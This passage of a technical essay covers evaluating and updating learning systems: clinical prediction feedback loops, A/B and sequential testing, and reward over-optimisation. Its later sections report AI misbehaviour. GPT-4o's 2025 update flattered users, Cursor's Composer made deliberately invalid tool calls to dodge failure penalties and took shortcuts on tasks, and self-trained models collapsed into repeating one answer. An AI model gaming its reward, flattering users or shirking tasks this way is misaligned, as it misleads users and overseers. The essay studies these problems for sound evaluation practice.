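| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Measured precision | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The system flags the same patients in every column. As treatment improves, fewer patients deteriorate and both measures fall. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective a model and its interventions are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

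Running both versions on the same patients does not solve the problem if only one of them triggers alerts. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The old version correctly flags 80 of them and triggers alerts, and treatment saves half of those 80. The new version runs silently and also flags 80 of the 100, made up of 60 that the old version flagged and the 20 that it missed. The records show 60 deteriorations, of which the old version flagged 40 and the new one 50, so their measured sensitivities are 67% and 83%. The silent version appears 17 points better even though both versions flag the same number of at-risk patients.

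In Wong and colleagues' sepsis study, only version 2 triggered alerts. Any sepsis that the alerts prevented would have made version 2's advantage look too small, while any extra cultures and antibiotics they prompted could have made it look too large.

A prediction can also cause the event it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a transplant patient with severe lung failure. A model puts the chance of survival at 9%, just below the 10% required for treatment with a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. The patient doesn't get the machine and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. A new version trained on such cases will predict even lower survival for similar patients. Its measured accuracy may be excellent because patients who could have survived are dying without the machine.

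### Retraining on altered outcomes

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A new version of the score trained on these outcomes will underestimate the risk for similar women, and doctors may then stop giving them aspirin.

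Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that is accurate but unhelpful. In another of the paper's examples, a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% could prompt a milder treatment that leaves the risk at exactly 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the patient should have had the full treatment.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses intensive care records to simulate a feedback loop in which a model's errors reinforce themselves. In the extreme case where clinicians accepted every prediction as the true label, false alarms entered the training data as real cases, and the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with the number of updates.

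In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated deployment with data from 130,000 patients under a milder assumption, that a fixed share of correct warnings prevented the predicted event. Even when that share was 5%, one round of retraining cut a mortality model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) from 0.44 to 0.27. The researchers had set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths each time. Across the simulations in the version published in 2023, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

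Prevented deaths may not explain all of this loss. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and only a little further, to 0.41, when 50% did. To represent neglect, the simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct all-clears into deaths, whatever share of correct warnings prevented a death. A few extra deaths among low-risk patients can mean that a model has to flag many more people to keep its sensitivity at 90%.

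Using one model can also distort the data for another. Preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths, and a mortality model developed after a kidney injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

Evidence from a deployed system suggests a smaller effect. CHARTWatch has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers also simulated retraining at different rates of prevented deterioration, and a rate of 10% came closest to what they had observed. They estimate that altered outcomes would reduce the AUROC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that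 the losses add up. A system retrained every few hours would have many more chances to accumulate these losses than one retrained once a year.

### Recording what clinicians did

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record which predictions clinicians act on, because most other remedies depend on this information. The record shows which outcomes treatment may have changed, but not what would have happened without it. Scoring the model only on patients whose alerts clinicians ignored doesn't solve this, since clinicians probably ignore the alerts that look wrong.

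Another option is to remove doubtful cases before retraining. Colacci and colleagues dropped patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the contamination. But it would be a poor way to evaluate a model. In the example where treatment saves half, it would remove 120 of the 160 flagged patients, including the 40 whom treatment saved and the 80 false alarms. The remaining 40 all deteriorated, so measured precision would be 100%.

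In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, neither removing patients whose predictions had been acted on nor giving the model information about earlier interventions fully restored its performance. Models given this information came to rely on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

### Estimating the untreated outcome

To score a warning fairly, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2026) points out that one method, propensity weighting, needs some variation in who gets treated, but hospitals often treat everyone above a fixed risk score and nobody below it.

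Evaluating a model only on the untreated control group of a randomized trial discards the rest of the data. Chen and colleagues also use the treated patients, weighting each by an estimate of how likely the outcome would have been without treatment. Including treated patients without these weights can favour the wrong model, because when treatment prevents the outcome, a model is penalized for giving high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most.

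The method was tested on a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients received a check-in call. It was used to compare how well Epic's model and LACE, an older risk index, predicted readmission. To detect Epic's advantage with 80% power, an evaluator needed more than 1,000 patients when using only the control group, but about 200 with the weighted method. This comparison shows how often the method detects an advantage, but not how often it would report one that does not exist. The estimated weights must also be accurate, which is hard to ensure with 200 patients.

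### Randomly withheld alerts

An evaluator may first want to know whether predictions change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before deployment and comparing the results. If α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the outcome rates under the two predictions and *m* is the average of the two rates, the number of cases needed in each group is

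$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\,m\,(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

for a test at the 5% level. Suppose 10% of all patients deteriorate without an alert and 5% with one. The formula gives 213 patients per group. Randomising only among patients whom the model flags, with rates of 50% and 25%, takes 29. These are minimum numbers, because at this size the test misses a real effect about half the time. Reaching 80% power takes roughly twice as many.

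Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would permanently withhold risk scores from a random group of patients and train each new version on their outcomes. The same group can also serve for evaluation. In the clinical example, withholding a random tenth of alerts affects 16 patients in every 1,000, of whom about eight would deteriorate instead of four. The evaluator learns from these patients that half of flagged patients deteriorate without treatment, and can recover the true precision of 50% and sensitivity of 80%. Estimating that precision to within 10 points requires withholding about 96 alerts, which would result in about 24 deteriorations that treatment would have prevented.

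The ethical objection is that the hospital knowingly denies some patients a useful warning. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that in many circumstances it is unethical not to withhold some warnings, because the alternatives expose everyone to inaccurate scores. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from their approach need only grow in proportion to *N*<sup>2/3</sup> for a population of *N*. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is four times as high, so the harm per patient falls by half. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may impose that harm on particular patients for the benefit of later ones.

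The objection is weaker when there is not enough treatment for everyone. In the Michigan trial, the same staff could keep making calls, but to patients picked at random rather than by a risk threshold. The university's review board classified the trial as quality improvement and waived patient consent.

Withholding warnings is hardest to defend once a warning system has been shown to save lives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) cites preliminary results from a randomized trial of the CONCERN warning system, in which mortality was 35.6% lower with the system. A hospital using such a system can still randomly assign patients to the old or the new version and count how many deteriorate in each group. Every patient then has a warning system, and each deterioration a version prevents counts in its favour. But this comparison provides no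 untreated outcomes, so the hospital would still lack clean data for training the next version.

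## Comparing versions in live use, update after update

Randomly assigning patients to an old or a new warning system exposes some of them to a version that has never influenced anyone's care. Evaluators can limit this risk by increasing the new version's influence in steps.

| Method | What the evaluator observes | Who bears the new version's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel running | Both versions' outputs on the same live cases | Nobody, as long as its output stays hidden |
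| Limited release | Obvious faults and users' reactions | A small group, often volunteers or employees |
| Randomised A/B test | The difference in real results between two comparable groups | Everyone whom chance assigns to it, often half of users |
| Staged expansion | The same difference at each stage, and rarer faults as the share grows | Few people at first, then more |

### From silent running to full release

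In silent parallel running, also called shadow mode, both versions process the same live cases, but people see only the old one's output. *The silent trial* describes such a test of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is due to an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing, but no infant's care depended on its output. The researchers found that the mix of patients' ages and affected sides had shifted, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

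A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would follow, misread or ignore the output, since nobody sees it. In a silent trial, as in replayed conversations, a system that acts in several steps can choose only its next step. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge differences in how researchers conduct silent trials of medical AI and what they measure.

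A limited release reveals crashes and gross errors, but not rare ones. If 1,000 cases pass without a serious failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at the 95% confidence level), which would mean 3,000 failures in a million cases. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so their results don't give a fair comparison with the old version.

An A/B test removes that difference by assigning users to versions at random. The season, the news and the mix of users then affect both groups alike, apart from random variation. But each user gets only one version, so the results can't be paired, and detecting the rise from 90% to 92% accuracy takes about 6,400 labelled cases instead of 1,200.

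In a staged expansion, the share of users with the new version might rise from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, as long as the results stay acceptable. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021), a review of research on online experiments, lists algorithms that Google and LinkedIn use to manage the increase. Adding up results across stages can be misleading. Suppose both versions succeed in 90% of cases on Friday and 80% on Saturday, when the questions are harder. The new version handles 10% of Friday's 10,000 cases and half of Saturday's 10,000. Its overall success rate is 81.7%, compared with 86.4% for the old version, only because a larger share of its cases came on Saturday. The evaluator has to compare the versions within each stage and then average the differences.

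### Separating an update from a changing environment

A before-and-after comparison can make a changed environment look like a bad update. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission to hospital. The model relied on information such as breathing rate and how patients arrived, and its performance dropped when COVID-19 changed both. In a before-and-after comparison, any update installed at that time would have looked harmful, even a good one.

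Keeping the old version running on a random share of cases separates the effect of the update from the effect of changing conditions. Suppose the old version was right in 90% of cases in March. In April, the new version handles 9,000 cases and gets 87% right, while the old one handles 1,000 and gets 84% right. The old version's accuracy fell 6 points because conditions changed, and the new version is 3 points better than the old one under April's conditions. Comparing only the old version in March with the new version in April would have shown a loss of 3 points.

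Giving the old version only a small share of the cases makes the comparison less precise. The standard error of the 3-point difference is 1.2 points here, but would be 0.7 if each version handled half the cases. If the evaluator can score an output without acting on it, running the old version silently on all cases is better. Either way, the old version has to stop learning, because otherwise it is no longer the version in use in March.

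### When users or machines affect each other

An A/B test assumes that one group's version does not affect the other group's results. That assumption often fails when machines share a space or users compete for the same goods. Suppose each robot in a warehouse makes 100 deliveries per shift. Half of the robots receive an update that makes them more assertive, and the others give way to them. The updated robots now make 110 deliveries each and the others 90, so the test shows a gain of 20. But once every robot has the update, they block each other and make only 95 deliveries each. If an update instead reduced congestion for all robots, including those without it, both groups would improve and the test would show no difference.

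The usual remedy is to randomise whole warehouses or cities instead of single robots or users. This costs a lot of precision because results from the same place resemble each other. With *m* cases per place and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 deliveries in each of 20 warehouses and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so the 20,000 deliveries provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Another option is to switch a whole warehouse between versions every few hours, as long as the effects of one period don't carry over into the next.

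Two versions of a learning system can also interfere with each other through their data. If both train on a shared log, the old version can learn from what the new one tried, and the difference between them shrinks. An update can also change the cases on which it is tested. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tries to correct for this in its approval test but does not prove that the whole procedure is safe.

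### Checking a test every day

People who run live tests want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Stopping an ordinary test this way greatly increases false positives. Its 5% error rate applies to a single look at a sample size fixed in advance, and each further look adds another chance of a false positive. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that the error rate can more than double within 10,000 observations. It reaches 100% if the test never ends.

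In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise an AI analyst that decides, in simulated 14-day product tests, whether to launch a new feature. One revision checked the data daily, and the rate of false launches rose to 17%. After the researchers' validation procedure rejected this revision, the language model proposed launching early only on very strong evidence and using an adjusted threshold on day 14. The final version's rate of false launches was 4.3%.

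Sequential tests allow an evaluator to look at any time. One way to build them is to treat the comparison as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the new version each time:

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda_i d_i)$$

Here *d* is +1 if only the new version gets the case right, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The evaluator must choose each λ before seeing the result. If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are at best fair, so the average capital can't rise above 1. Suppose the evaluator stops and declares an improvement as soon as the capital reaches 20. The chance of a false positive is then at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks, because a higher chance would push the average capital above 1.

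For the update that fixes errors on 4% of cases and makes new ones on 2%, the best stake is a third of the capital. With that stake, the capital reaches 20 after about 55 disagreements on average, or a little over 900 cases, which is close to the 920 that a one-sided test of fixed size needs for 80% power. However, an unlucky run can take twice as long, and the evaluator doesn't know the best stake in advance. Johari and colleagues' test instead averages over many possible effect sizes. In their simulations, misjudging the typical spread of effects by a factor of 10 made tests less than 5% longer on average.

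The same idea gives confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever the test stops. They are useful because a test that stops at the first clear result tends to overstate the gain. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the sequential version kept the false positive rate below 5%.

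### One hundred and fifty tests in a month

Sequential testing solves the problem of looking at one update many times, but a learning system also produces many updates. Five a day for 30 days, roughly the pace of Cursor's five-hour cycle, make 150 tests. If none of the updates changes anything, a one-sided test at the 5% level will still make seven or eight of them look like gains. The chance of at least one false gain in *G* tests with an error rate η is

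$$1-(1-\eta)^G$$

which is 99.95% here. A more realistic case is that 10 of the 150 updates are real improvements. With 80% power, the test approves eight of these, along with seven of the 140 worthless ones. Nearly half of the approved updates are then worthless, although every single test had an error rate of 5%.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% among all the tests. Sun, Zeng and Wang give update number *r* a share proportional to 1/*r*², so the shares never add up to more than a fixed total, however many updates follow. Later updates therefore need much stronger evidence. With a total of 5%, the 150th update has to pass at a level of about 0.0000014, and detecting the two-point gain would take about 4,600 paired cases instead of 920.

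A milder goal is to limit the share of approved updates that are harmful. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) does this with a method called TRUST. It tests each update with the betting approach and relaxes the threshold as approvals accumulate, because a single mistake is then a smaller share of the approved updates. In the paper's experiments, AI agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflows over 30 rounds, on three benchmarks with two language models.

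| Approval rule | Approved updates that were no improvement | Average final gain | Average largest fall along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 23.6 points | 5.0 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points | 0.05 points |

Accepting every update that scored higher did little lasting harm, since later gains made up for most of the mistakes. The main difference was that users would have had a noticeably worse system at times. Two stricter rules, which limited the chance of making any mistake at all, let through only three updates between them across all runs, so their systems hardly improved.

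TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, the method guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of approved updates are at least 10 points worse than their predecessors. The counts of worthless updates are approximate because the researchers judged each update on 300 test questions.

### Small losses that add up

Some updates are meant to make a system cheaper or faster rather than more accurate, and a company may accept them as long as accuracy doesn't fall by more than a set margin. If the margin is one point and each version is compared only with the previous one, ten accepted updates can lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Comparing every update with a fixed reference version, such as the first release, keeps all later versions at 89% or above, apart from testing errors.

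Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this kind of decline in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They call it bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with. In one simulation, a developer kept proposing changes that alternately lowered sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points in one measure if the other improved.

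| Each update compared with | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| All approved versions, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 78.1% |

A fixed reference doesn't protect later gains. If a system has improved from 90% to 96%, a fall to 89% would still pass. In a second simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then repeatedly got worse and better again. Comparing only with the first version led to a final sensitivity and specificity of about 75%, while comparing with all approved versions, or with only the last one, led to about 80%. Comparing with only the last version therefore isn't always harmful, but it fails when many small losses come in a row.

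Requiring a new version to hold up against all approved versions slows progress somewhat. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% with this rule and 77.1% when a new version had to hold up against only the last one.

The more serious limitation is that these rules assume a stable environment. Feng, Emerson and Simon also simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing. In those conditions, the rule that compared updates with all approved versions ended with a sensitivity of about 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. It had approved a version that did well under conditions that soon disappeared. The reference version therefore has to run on current cases, since its old score may no longer apply. Feng, Emerson and Simon also suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval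 in between.

### What repeated use of a test set gives away

To reduce the number of labels they need, developers often test many versions on the same set of cases. If they keep the changes that scored well and build on them, later versions become adapted to those cases, even if nobody has trained the system on them. A system that keeps notes on past work may also store the test questions, so the evaluator should erase anything the system saved during a test.

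Even yes-or-no approval decisions reveal information about the test data. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a prediction model and learned only whether each was approved. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer altered the weight of one irrelevant variable at a time and continued in the same direction after each approval. With 100 test cases and a 10% error rate per test, the chance of approving at least one inferior model was 75%. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

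The safest remedy is to test every update on new cases. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can release less information, for example by rounding the scores, adding random noise or reporting only whether an update passed. Rounding and noise generally give a firm guarantee only when the test set is very large.

If the developer learns nothing about the test set except yes-or-no answers, each possible sequence of answers leads to one next version. For 15 updates there are 32,767 possible versions, and the evaluator can divide the permitted error among all of them. Dividing it equally makes the test for each update very strict, so Feng, Pennello and colleagues pass the error allowance of each approved update on to later ones and account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 updates, this raised the average number of approvals from 2 to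 as many as 5.5.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tried a related method, REUSE, on a language model that repeatedly revised a program for classifying forest types. The 30 runs each had 200 rounds of up to eight proposed revisions, all tested on the same 2,000 cases. Always accepting the revision with the largest measured gain led to 390 approvals, 75 of which brought no real improvement. REUSE approved only about 96 revisions, all real improvements, and its final programs were about as accurate as those from the first approach.

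The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from leaked information. A simpler rule, which divided the permitted error equally but ignored leakage, also made no false approvals. It was too strict with 2,000 cases, where the final gain was 2.4 points instead of 7.0, but with 10,000 cases its gain nearly matched that of the more complex rule. Sun, Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that reusing benchmarks often does less harm in practice than worst-case theory predicts.

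### Checking that old abilities remain

A model can lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Feng, Phillips and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers retrain a model only on the most recent data. Training on all past data reduces the risk, but the model may then adapt too slowly to real changes. They suggest first running the planned update procedure on historical data to see how much the model forgets and how useful the older data still are.

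An average score can hide forgetting. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 2 points on 98% of cases but lowers it from 90% to 40% on the other 2%, which concern tax returns. Overall accuracy still rises by almost a point. A live test in July might include no tax questions, so users would discover the loss only the following spring.

The evaluator therefore needs a separate set of labelled cases for each important ability, including seasonal and rare ones, and has to run it after every update. For ability *k*, a common measure of forgetting is

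$$F_k = \max_{j<T} a_{j,k} - a_{T,k}$$

where *a*<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> is the score of version *j* and *T* is the current version. The highest of many past scores is partly luck, so this measure can suggest forgetting where there is none. Running the best earlier version and the current one on the same new cases gives a fairer comparison. With 20 abilities and a 5% error rate for each, about one false alarm per update is also normal, and a second sample can show whether the loss is real.

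Old test cases also need maintenance. If the tax rules have changed, a version that gives the new answer will fail the old test, and experts have to correct the expected answer before anyone counts the failure as forgetting. Developers who see the results after each update can also tune the system to the cases in a set, so each set needs some new ones from time to time.

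## When the measure rises and the real goal does not

Tuning a system to a fixed set of test cases is one example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For a learning system, the target is usually a proxy for the real goal, such as users' approval in place of good advice. Even picking the versions with the best proxy scores can mislead developers. Training on the proxy can do more damage, because the system may learn behaviour that raises the score without helping anyone.

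### Choosing the highest score also selects for error

Suppose each candidate version has a true quality *X*, and the proxy score adds an unrelated error *Z* that averages zero. The candidate with the highest score is probably good, but it has probably also had a favourable error. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, and μ is the average quality, the expected true quality of a candidate with proxy score *x̂* is

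$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mu + (\hat{x}-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a slightly more general form of this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error vary equally across candidates, on average half of the winner's measured advantage comes from error. Suppose a developer picks the best of 100 updates, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will typically score about 7 points above the average candidate but be only 3.5 points better. If the updates are more alike in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error is unchanged, the winner will typically score 5.6 points above average but be only 1.1 points better.

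Picking the highest score is still worthwhile here, since a higher score means higher expected quality, but the developer should expect the actual quality to be lower than the score. A second test on new cases will reveal the overestimate if it came from chance in the sample, but not if the measure is consistently biased. A judge model that favours long answers, for example, will inflate the score again.

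### When a system learns to produce the error

Selection can only exploit errors that already exist among the candidates, but training can create larger ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. A reward model is a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and its scores serve as the reward in training. If longer answers were always better in the data it learned from, it may score them higher without limit. A chatbot trained on those scores will write longer and longer answers, well past the point where the extra length helps.

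The true score can fall while the proxy rises, which researchers call over-optimisation. Reward hacking is the broader term for getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. It requires no intent to deceive, since training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In the surrogate paradox, a signal ranks worse actions above better ones, so training on it can worsen real results from the start.

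### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training reward.

OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Khaleej Times, carrying New York Times reporting). They then A/B tested these on some users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

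The company's offline tests also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Experienced staff also talk with each new model before release, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. OpenAI says some testers felt this model was "slightly" off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times's findings, says instead that the team responsible for tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update despite its staff's doubts because the results from users were good.

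OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new part of the reward. That part used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the test also counted such votes, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their votes will learn to agree with them, and a test that counts their votes will show this as an improvement. A larger test would have given a more precise measurement, but of the same wrong quantity. The votes may not have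 been the only cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### Cursor's online training

Cursor first trained on live user reactions with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

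$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. A model could raise that rate by making only obvious suggestions, so the number of accepted suggestions matters too. If the new model had as many opportunities to make suggestions as the old one, users accepted 1.01 times as many (0.79 × 1.28), so they apparently got as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

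It is fine for Tab to stay silent, but someone who gives Composer a task expects it to do the work. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.6, while an invalid call brings no reward or penalty, so the invalid call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

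Asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits helped Composer's reward for the same reason. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the original reward gave it no reason to stop asking.

In an A/B test, online training of Composer 1.5 made edits remain in users' code 2.28% more often, made users send dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and reduced latency by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Since Cursor trains on users' reactions, the first two measures may also be close to the reward itself, which was the weakness of OpenAI's test.

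### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every step between a user's reaction and the final reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so every attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

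The GPT-4o case shows why that condition matters. Users in the A/B test preferred the flattering version, so their votes gave no sign that the flattery was a fault. Cursor's argument is strongest for tricks that harm the user immediately, such as a broken tool call that leaves the work undone. It is weaker when the user likes the fault or discovers it much later. Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon to show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

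Cursor says its own monitoring caught the excess of clarifying questions. The company has also caught tricks that didn't involve users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. The company found both tricks with AI monitoring tools.

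Still, how the GPT-4o case ended partly supports Cursor. User feedback helped reveal the fault within days of the full release, and The Decoder reports a massive public backlash. People could complain in their own words about what was wrong, and counts of votes and return visits don't capture that detail.

### Tracking the proxy and the true score together

To find out when two scores diverge, researchers have to measure both throughout training. Human judgments were too expensive for this in 2022, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

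The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the distance between the optimised model's answers and those of the original model (the square root of a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The gold score fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

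This experiment does not measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what is good for people. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, flattery would have counted as progress. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

### Learning from a model's own answers

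Newer experiments often use mathematics problems, where researchers know the right answers but can hide them from the model. In majority-vote training, the model answers each problem many times and gets a reward for every answer that matches its most common one. Other methods reward the model's confidence. Both approaches are attractive for a learning system because they don't need the right answers.

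In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two collections of problems, it essentially matched the peak performance of a model trained on the right answers. On a third, with about 17,000 problems, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The self-assigned reward jumped just as real accuracy fell. The model had begun writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the problem. Repeating one answer maximizes this reward because identical answers always agree.

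*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that gave 0 as its final answer to two science problems, one about a sugar solution and the other about a spinning wheel. Its working had reached the right result both times, but the 0 earned the full reward because only 0 matched the model's other answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They attribute this to sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already favours. If each update doubles the odds of an answer that starts with a 40% share, its share grows to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three updates, whether it is right or wrong. When they trained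 a model on 25 problems one at a time, only three of its preferred answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The confidence reward can fail just as completely. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), two models became steadily more confident in their answers while their accuracy on a math test fell to zero.

### When the two scores part

These methods succeed early on even though the majority is often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the fact that each training update combines many problems. Mistakes that differ from problem to problem push the model in different directions and largely cancel out. If a fraction ε of the true rewards flips at random, the expected update shrinks to (1 − 2ε) of its size but keeps its direction. With 30% of rewards wrong, the model learns at 40% of the speed. The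 researchers also flipped the same share of rewards by a common rule, withholding the reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. Every error then favoured short answers, and the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

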